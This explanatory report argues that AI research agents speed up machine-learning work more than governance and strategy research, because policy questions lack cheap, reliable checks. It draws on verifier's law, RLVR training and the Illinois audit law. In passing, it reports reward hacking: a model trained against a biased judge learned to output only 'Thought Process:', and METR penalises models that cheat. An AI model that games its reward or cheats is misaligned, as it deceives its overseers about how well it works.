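# Why governance and strategy questions resist automation by AI research agents

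## Two kinds of research and what it means to automate them

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as code, search and documents. These agents now do much of the daily work in machine learning, the field that produces AI systems. Governance research, a separate field, studies which rules, institutions and agreements should apply to AI and how they would work. Strategy research, or macrostrategy, deals with the largest questions about the arrival of advanced AI: what is coming, what matters most and what to do first.

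Researchers disagree about whether AI agents can speed up governance and strategy research as they are speeding up machine learning research. If they cannot, AI companies will develop the technology faster and faster while the people who study how to govern it work at about their old speed.

### What research agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes in detail how the company uses agents in its research. It divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January 2026, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level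 planning was still a minimal part of their output. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example of a single job that Claude did. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

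Agents can also run whole projects. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that post-trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, turning a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, they raised its score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The maker's own released version scores 66.5. The paper concludes that anyone with enough computing power and an automatic way to score the behaviour they want can have agents do the same.

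All this is assistance as long as a person chooses the question, defines what would count as an answer and decides whether to believe the result. An agent replaces a researcher when it does those things too. OpenAI draws a similar line between a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and an "automated AI researcher", which would advance the field under human supervision. The company believes it reached the first goal in September 2026 and aims to reach the second by March 2028. For now, its staff set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

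Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. In the company's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

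Anthropic explains the difference using the stages of an employee's career. A beginner gets a specific instruction, such as to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can handle the first two kinds of work but still has large gaps in choosing goals.

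One experiment came close to testing whether agents can replace researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days for each, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

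### What governance and strategy researchers produce

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines its field broadly, as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect AI. Some of the work it covers clarifies the problem, including forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, wargames, and case studies of how governments handled earlier technologies. Other work maps the options by identifying which companies, agencies and states could act, what levers each holds, and who could influence them. Prescriptive work ranks priorities and makes proposals, including legal analyses of what existing authorities permit, designs for licensing regimes, and plans for new international institutions.

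Much of this work never becomes public. The review estimates that it captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because significant research stays in drafts and unpublished papers. A governance researcher's main product in a given month may be a memo that a handful of officials read.

Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, compiled a list of open questions, drawing often on other people's lists. Forethought, a macrostrategy group that started work in 2024, has published an agenda that reaches further into the future. The first four questions below come from Barnard and Robertson and the last from Forethought, all in slightly shortened form:

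- By how much do standards from NIST, the US standards agency, reduce accident rates on average?
- What effect have US export controls on chips had on Chinese AI companies?
- How can anyone make sure that developers do not game safety tests, as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests?
- How likely is an AI arms race between the United States and China?
- What rights should digital beings have?

These questions need different kinds of answers. The NIST question has a numerical answer, although Barnard and Robertson warn that good data and natural experiments are scarce. The answer to the arms race question is a probability, which later events may or may not support. The question about digital beings depends on what people ought to value, and more data would help answer only part of it.

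### Checks, ground truth and taste

A check, or verifier, is any procedure for determining whether an answer is right or good. Software engineers use test suites, which run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. Mathematicians can use a proof checker, a program that checks a formal proof line by line. A measured outcome can also serve as a check, as can a human or machine judge who grades the answer.

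Some checks are much less reliable than others. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of anyone's opinion of the work being judged. For a forecast of rain tomorrow, the ground truth is whether it rains. A reviewer's mark is a check on the work, but even an expert's mark isn't ground truth, because it is an opinion.

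A crisp task has clear criteria for success that experts agree on, and a fuzzy task doesn't. Rerunning the code behind a published paper to see whether it produces the same numbers is crisp, while deciding what a team should build next quarter is fuzzy. Governance and machine-learning research both include tasks of each kind. For example, looking up the date a statute takes effect is a crisp task in governance research, and judging whether a line of work can still produce useful results is a fuzzy task in machine learning. Crisp tasks can also be extremely hard, because the term refers to how people recognise success, not how much effort it takes.

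Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Anthropic uses the term for choosing problems that matter, telling sound results from doubtful ones and recognizing when an approach will lead nowhere. It says these are among the things people do better than its models "for now".

### A training recipe and an audit law

Two examples recur throughout this report. The first, from machine learning, is whether a given change to the training recipe lowers a language model's error on held-out text (text the model never saw in training).

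A researcher changes one thing in the recipe, such as the schedule that sets how fast the model learns, then trains a small model and measures how well it predicts the held-out text. A common measure is bits per byte. The model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and its error is larger the less probability it gave to what really came next. Adding up these errors gives a total in units called nats, and then:

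bits per byte = total nats / (ln 2 × total bytes)

Lower scores are better. At a score of 1, a compression program built on the model would need one bit to store each byte of text, which normally takes eight.

*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a run in which nine agents tried 75 experiments on this question. They used a small model and tested each change on the same held-out web text, about 21 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept seven changes, which together lowered the starting recipe's score from 0.99476 to 0.97769. The team also measured how much the score varies when the same recipe is trained with different random seeds, and found a variation of about 0.001. The total gain was about 17 times as large.

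Other researchers instead set a target level of error and measure how long training takes to reach it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a task adapted from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set level of error in the least time on eight H100 chips.

The second example is the policy question of whether a state should require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Illinois became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for developers by the law firm Morrison Foerster, much of the Act follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither of those requires annual independent audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly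 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, so their requirements could matter well beyond their borders.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later, such a company must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require security measures such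 as review on its own premises.

The Illinois Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to make related disclosures. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main duties, which include following one's own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations.

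The public will therefore see the first audit reports in 2028 at the earliest. The state's emergency management agency must deliver its first annual report, with anonymised information on safety incidents and any recommended changes to the Act, by January 1, 2029. Those documents can show whether companies follow their frameworks and what has gone wrong. Effects on catastrophic risk could take much longer to appear. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A few years without such an incident would be weak evidence that the audits had helped.

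### The argument and three replies

Anthropic writes that AI able to develop its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The argument that governance research will fall behind starts from the claim that AI systems improve fastest at tasks where many attempts can be checked easily and reliably. Machine-learning research has many such tasks, while the central questions of governance and strategy have few or none. On this argument, AI will therefore speed up its own development more than the work of governing it.

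Barnard and Robertson, though they were writing about human researchers, argue that important parts of governance can be measured, such as the effect of standards or liability rules on accident rates. Anthropic suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked, and it already tries to measure their progress. Kirgis and colleagues argue that much machine-learning research goes beyond tasks that can be checked automatically. If so, AI development depends on the same kind of judgement as governance.

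## Why AI improves fastest where answers are cheap to check

People who expect AI development to outrun governance usually begin their argument with how companies train their models. When a program can check the answers, a company can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and learn from each result, far more than if an expert had to spend an afternoon assessing every answer. The program is also useful after training, because the model can use it to see that an attempt failed and try again.

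### Training with an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by having it try many answers and using an automatic check to select which ones to strengthen. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. RLVR replaces that second model with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

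The training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final answer with an answer key. In programming it runs the code against tests.
3. The training software compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely, then moves on to another problem.

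In a widely used version, the size of each adjustment depends on this score:

score = (mark − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer passes, it scores +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to be able to solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it.

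Nobody has to read the model's answers during this training, so the main cost of doing more of it is computing. But it works only where something outside the model can verify the output objectively. Even then, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of these methods, the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, tests can show that a program returns the right outputs, but not whether another engineer could maintain it.

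### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposed "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei began with tasks that take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. But checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and someone can make up a diet in one sentence, though testing it on a general population would take years.

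He listed five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** the check can handle many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

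Wei noted that most AI benchmarks lack the last property, because each answer is either right or wrong. Averaging the marks over many examples still gives a graded score.

The training-recipe question has most of the five properties. Everyone who measures bits per byte on the same text gets a comparable number, and the measure is fine enough to rank similar recipes. Random variation is small compared with the gains that agents have found, and a laboratory can test many recipes side by side. The exception is speed, since training even a small model takes far more than a few seconds. The question of whether states should require audits of AI developers has almost none of these properties.

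People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei's examples were answer keys for competition mathematics and test cases for programming exercises. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but with a good set of tests, checking each new attempt takes almost no effort. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would help, but many answers would still need looking up. If Wei is right about this, people can make more fields checkable by doing this kind of preparation.

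Wei's main example of what a good check makes possible was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can immediately check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, and smaller hexagons score better. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

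As further evidence, he noted that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei observed, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have long records of progress on tasks that are easy to check and few records for the rest, which makes the two hard to compare. Wei also gave no scale for measuring how verifiable a task is, so "proportional" is best read loosely.

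### What a check adds after training

Suppose a trained model answers a certain kind of hard question correctly 5% of the time. A single answer is almost worthless. If the model makes 100 independent attempts, though, the probability that at least one is right is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 1 − 0.006 = 0.994

A user who runs 100 attempts can then use a perfect check to pick out a correct answer about 99% of the time, without any improvement in the model.

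With a poor check, most of that benefit disappears. Take a judge that accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On average, the 100 attempts contain 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones:

| | Attempts | A perfect check accepts | The 70/30 judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 32 |
| Right answers as a share of the total | 5% | 100% | 11% |

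About 11% of the answers this judge accepts are right (3.5 / 32 = 0.109). Making more attempts doesn't raise that share. A thousand attempts would yield about 320 accepted answers, of which about 35 would be right, with no way to tell which. The share is low mainly because the judge accepts too many wrong answers. If it still missed 30% of the right answers but accepted only 1% of the wrong ones, the share would rise to 79%.

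Automated checkers differ in how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept an answer to a mathematics problem, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a language model acting as the judge produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers it accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers it rejected).

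Asking several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as AI judges tend to. If two independent 70/30 judges both accept an answer, it is right 22% of the time, and if five do, it is right 78% of the time. But in one study in the survey, nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

A noisy judge can be more useful in training than in picking a single answer. If its errors are random, the learning signal is proportional to the difference between the rates at which it accepts right and wrong answers, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model should learn more slowly but in the right direction, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when the marks were correct.

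Other models tolerate fewer marking errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the marks, the same error rate as the 70/30 judge. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn to trigger them. One group trained a model against a judge that gave too much credit to phrases that usually introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

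### Evidence from software

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three of four measures. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which have improved about two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify.

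The fourth measure was based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code to classify data. It showed no speed-up, even though a program can score its results too. WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, this result suggests that automatic scoring isn't enough to produce fast progress.

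Very large programming jobs provide more striking evidence. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described giving agents software engineering (SWE) projects that would take one person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and which measurements to use, then left most of the work to the agents.

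Greenblatt estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. In one project, they came close to matching or beating a large commercial program in some respects, but they fell short in others and left bugs and missing features. The other project looked likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was low quality, and Greenblatt had to remind the agents to keep going and to tidy up. He chose not to identify the projects, so others can't repeat the test or check his estimates.

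Greenblatt described the results using time horizons, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. He tentatively estimated that in March 2026 the horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's own tasks, while he had expected it to be about 4 times as long. He thought the horizon for succeeding nine times out of ten was much shorter.

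Greenblatt attributes the faster progress on tasks with easily checked answers to hill-climbing, in which an agent writes its own tests, then spends a very long time making small changes and keeping those that raise its score. The agent still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of its mistakes and it can fix them. On other tasks, agents make similar mistakes and often fail to notice them. An agent that could always notice and repair its errors could in principle finish a task of any length, so Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

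Greenblatt thinks it helps twice when a task is easy to check, first when a company trains the model and again when the model does the work. He sorted tasks into those that an agent can check for itself, those that only the company can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seemed to fall much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. Forecasting belongs in the second group, because a company can train a model on past events, but an agent predicting next year's events can't look up what happened. If Greenblatt is right, training on questions with known answers will close only part of the gap between forecasting and the tasks in the first group.

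He also found that agents had "quite bad" taste and judgement in many areas, particularly where reinforcement learning is difficult, and that these were improving considerably more slowly than general skill at carrying out tasks. He suspected that outside the areas where companies train intensively, taste comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining had been improving perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall, but he expected it might improve especially fast in 2026, in which case judgement could catch up quickly.

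### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so around 9% led to a published result. A success rate this low is useful only if someone can tell which attempts worked.

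A computer can do much of that work for the papers that came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 45% of the papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to judging such proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on.

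Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement means what the paper claims. Xena illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write the theorem for all "natural numbers". In Lean these include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, but would reject any attempted proof.

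An expert can usually spot such a slip quickly. Checking takes much more work when a statement relies on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used its system to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. He considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

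The Lean code in OpenAI's release also covers less than the 45% figure might suggest. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Running a check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The guide's author ran out of memory trying to check it on his own machine, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even so, checking the proof this way takes far less effort than having people read it.

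More than half of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code, which fits poorly with a strict reading of verifier's law. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A long proof in ordinary prose therefore fails Wei's tests of speed and scale, yet AI is good at writing these proofs too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who specialize in formal proof, wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

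One possible explanation is that skills learned on problems with automatic checks carry over to closely related work without them. If they carry over widely, a field with few checks could still benefit from training in other fields. Mathematics alone can't show how widely they carry over, because a proof in prose closely resembles a formal one, and both are either valid or not. Greenblatt doubted that taste, at least, transfers well between fields.

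### A test on METR's tasks

In 2026 a researcher used METR's data to test whether agents do better than expected on tasks where they can easily tell how well they are doing, and found almost no support for this. If agents are strong because they can check their work, that pattern might appear within a single collection of tasks. The researcher also tested several other explanations and found almost no support for any of them.

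The researcher first measured which tasks were unusually hard or easy for AI. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate on a task from the time a human expert needs. The researcher subtracted each model's actual success rate from the predicted one and averaged the differences over four models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). A positive average meant that a task was harder for AI than its length would suggest.

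Another model, GPT-5.4, then entered each task's environment with the same tools as the agents and graded the task on about 25 properties, most of them yes or no. Several concerned checking, such as whether an agent could see its exact score easily and without limit, or at least calculate a reasonable substitute. Others included whether an agent could make progress in small steps, whether the task needed new ideas, and whether it resembled the tasks that companies train on. One property combined several others to represent Greenblatt's description.

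The researcher named the three most promising properties before running the full analysis, and used three statistics to compare each with task difficulty. The effects were small, the margins of error were wide, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Among a larger group of properties, only one reached statistical significance in the expected direction: whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was barely significant, and on only one of the three statistics.

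The researcher still believed that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others, and thought the most likely problem with the analysis was the narrow range of METR's tasks. Nearly all of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and every one has an automatic grader, so a company could train on any of them. The tasks differed mostly in whether the agent could check its own progress, so the analysis couldn't compare software with a field such as policy, where even the company would have no grader. Greenblatt's factor of 20 came from comparing METR's tasks with a different kind of task.

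The study had other weaknesses. The researcher checked only some of GPT-5.4's grades, and a yes or no is a crude way to describe many of the properties. METR's estimates of human working time are imprecise, and METR gives a model a score of zero when it cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. There may also have been too few tasks to separate the effects of 25 overlapping properties. METR's original collection had 170, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, but 66 of those were very short tasks of a kind the researcher left out, which would leave about a hundred.

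After reading many records of agents at work, the researcher guessed that two things matter most to how well agents do on software tasks: how closely a task resembles the training data, and whether an agent can improve its work step by step using feedback. METR has offered a similar explanation for why agents do better on MirrorCode, a newer set of programming tasks, than on its main collection. MirrorCode tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check their work against, but companies may also be training on similar tasks.

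A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested another cause, arguing that agents do well on the very large software projects mainly because such projects are easy to break up and delegate. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a giant team of people who each know little about the whole. On this view, better checks alone wouldn't let agents take over a large policy question. Someone would also have to find a way to divide it into pieces that agents could work on separately.

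## Why policy and strategy questions have no cheap check

Even if someone divided a large policy question into pieces and gave each piece to an agent, the agents would still need to find out whether their answers were any good. A programming agent can test its code by running it, but an agent that recommends an audit law can't enact a hundred versions of the law and keep the one that works best.

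Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that solutions to social policy problems have no immediate or ultimate test. They called these problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. A chess player knows when the game is won, and a chemist can confirm the structure of a compound, but planners trying to reduce crime in a city can never confirm that the problem is solved, so they stop when the money or time runs out.

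"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) concludes that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. The argument about AI doesn't depend on a claim that strong. Even if every policy question had some test, governance research could fall behind if its tests were much slower or less reliable than those in machine learning.

### Obstacles to testing a policy

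A policy's effects arrive over years, and the early ones can mislead. US export controls on chips might hold back Chinese AI companies for three years and then leave China with a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers. The controls would look like a success after three years but might look like a failure after fifteen. Rittel and Webber thought that the consequences of public policies in general keep spreading, so a planner can never add them all up.

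Delay also limits how many attempts anyone can make. The nine agents in the *AutoScientists* experiment tried 75 changes to a training recipe in one run. If each trial of an audit law took three years, 75 trials in a row would take 225 years.

States could shorten the wait by trying different laws at the same time, but there would still be few cases, and no two would be alike. Rittel and Webber warned planners against copying San Francisco's subway in a city that looked similar, because an unnoticed difference might matter more than all the similarities. Some of the largest questions in strategy research concern events that can happen only once, such as the first arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

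A small calculation shows how little a few years of experience can teach about rare events. Suppose that without audits AI would cause a catastrophe in 2% of years, and that audits either halve this to 1% or do nothing. (These figures are invented.) An observer starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Each year without a catastrophe is slightly more probable if audits work:

0.99 / 0.98 = 1.0102

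After ten such years, the odds that audits work have risen to 1.0102^10 = 1.107 to 1, so the observer's confidence has gone from 50% to 52.5%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened in the tenth year instead, confidence would fall to 35%, which is also inconclusive. Researchers can count something more common, such as near misses, but then they have to assume that fewer near misses mean fewer catastrophes.

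Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy, whereas a machine-learning researcher can retrain a model with the old recipe and compare the results. Comparing Illinois with a state that has no audit law wouldn't isolate the law's effect, because people in both states use the same models. If audits make a company more careful, the other state benefits too, and the two records will look alike. Comparing Illinois before and after the law isn't much better, because laws in California and New York apply to many of the same companies and the models will have changed in the meantime.

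Publishing advice can also change the situation it describes. Suppose an analyst warns that companies will move their riskiest work somewhere auditors can't see. If lawmakers then close the gap and no company tries it, the warning will look mistaken even though it prevented the problem. A forecast of an arms race could instead help cause one, if officials who believe it spend more on AI and their rivals respond. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who hopes to steer public debate would have to predict how people will react to a statement, how others will react to them, and how institutions will interpret the whole pattern.

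Feedback of this kind can be worse than none. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. His record of predictions would have looked excellent, and an AI system trained on it would have learned to examine patients in the same deadly way.

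Trial and error also works only when mistakes do little lasting harm. Rittel and Webber observed that a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily fix it if it works badly. Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers that define it) is similar, because the developer can't take them back once other people have copied them. An audit law is easier to reverse, since Illinois can amend or repeal it, but by then companies will have reorganised around it and auditors will have built businesses on it.

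Finally, people can agree on every fact about a policy and still disagree about whether it succeeded. For example, an audit requirement might prevent one serious accident in a decade, cost each company $20 million a year and delay several useful medical products by months. Someone who cares most about catastrophes and someone who cares most about new medicines could accept all of this and reach opposite verdicts. More data about audits wouldn't give them the same priorities. Rittel and Webber argued that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity.

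### Scoring the two examples

The five properties in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* give a rough way to compare the training-recipe question with the audit question:

| Property | Does this change to the recipe lower the model's error? | Should a state require annual audits? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | No |
| Speed | No, but fast enough for 75 trials in a run | No, it takes years |
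| Scale | Yes | No |
| Low noise | Mostly | No |
| Graded reward | Yes | Only as a matter of opinion |

Laboratories already share a way to measure error on questions of objective truth, but two legislators judging an audit law would first have to agree on which of its effects matter, and how much.

Neither question meets the standard for speed, and the audit question takes years longer than the standard allows. On scale, the number of audit laws depends on how many legislatures are willing to pass one, and the effects of each law spill over into other jurisdictions.

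The recipe only mostly meets the low-noise condition. The total gain in the *AutoScientists* run was far too large to be luck, but the individual changes lowered the score by an average of only about 0.0024, little more than twice the random variation, so one or two of the smaller ones might have been luck. A change that helps a small model may also fail to help a large one. For the audit law, if the risks were similar to those in the calculation above, it would take generations to distinguish any effect on catastrophes from chance.

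Researchers can rank training recipes by bits per byte, measured to several decimal places. Experts could also rank ten drafts of an audit law, but the ranking would reflect their opinions, and other experts might reverse it. Counting the violations that auditors find wouldn't solve the problem, because a rising count could mean either that companies were behaving worse or that auditors were looking harder.

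### What political experts learn from experience

Governments have always made policy without quick tests, and experienced analysts may have developed good judgement anyway. If so, AI systems could learn that judgement by imitating them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting evidence on how well such analysts predict events.

*Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the project, describes how Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes and asked how likely each one was on a scale of 0 to 10, with the three numbers adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. He then waited to see which outcome occurred.

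The project gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain didn't. Tetlock famously compared the experts with a dart-throwing chimp. *How to see the future and know it when you see it*, by Tetlock and Gardner, describes the chimp as a metaphor for a baseline.

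In his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins finds some truth in the common reading of Tetlock's study, that experts are terrible forecasters, but adds that other people were worse and simple algorithms were better. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The two accounts differ partly because Tetlock used several comparison groups. The experts beat students who had read short briefings, but not well-informed people working outside their own specialities.

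Kahneman and Klein thought the experts' knowledge helped so little because of the subject, not because of the experts themselves. The two psychologists came from opposing camps. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and they have long practice with fast, clear feedback.

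Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, from signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. They had seen many sick babies, and they soon learned from the blood tests and the baby's condition whether they were right. Someone who picks individual stocks also gets fast feedback, but has nothing reliable to learn from, because any useful public information has already moved the price.

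Kahneman and Klein called both long-term political forecasting and stock picking "zero-validity" environments, meaning that the outcomes are effectively unpredictable. To explain why, they asked readers to imagine the 20th century if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They also noted that intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgements can make analysts overconfident about long-term ones.

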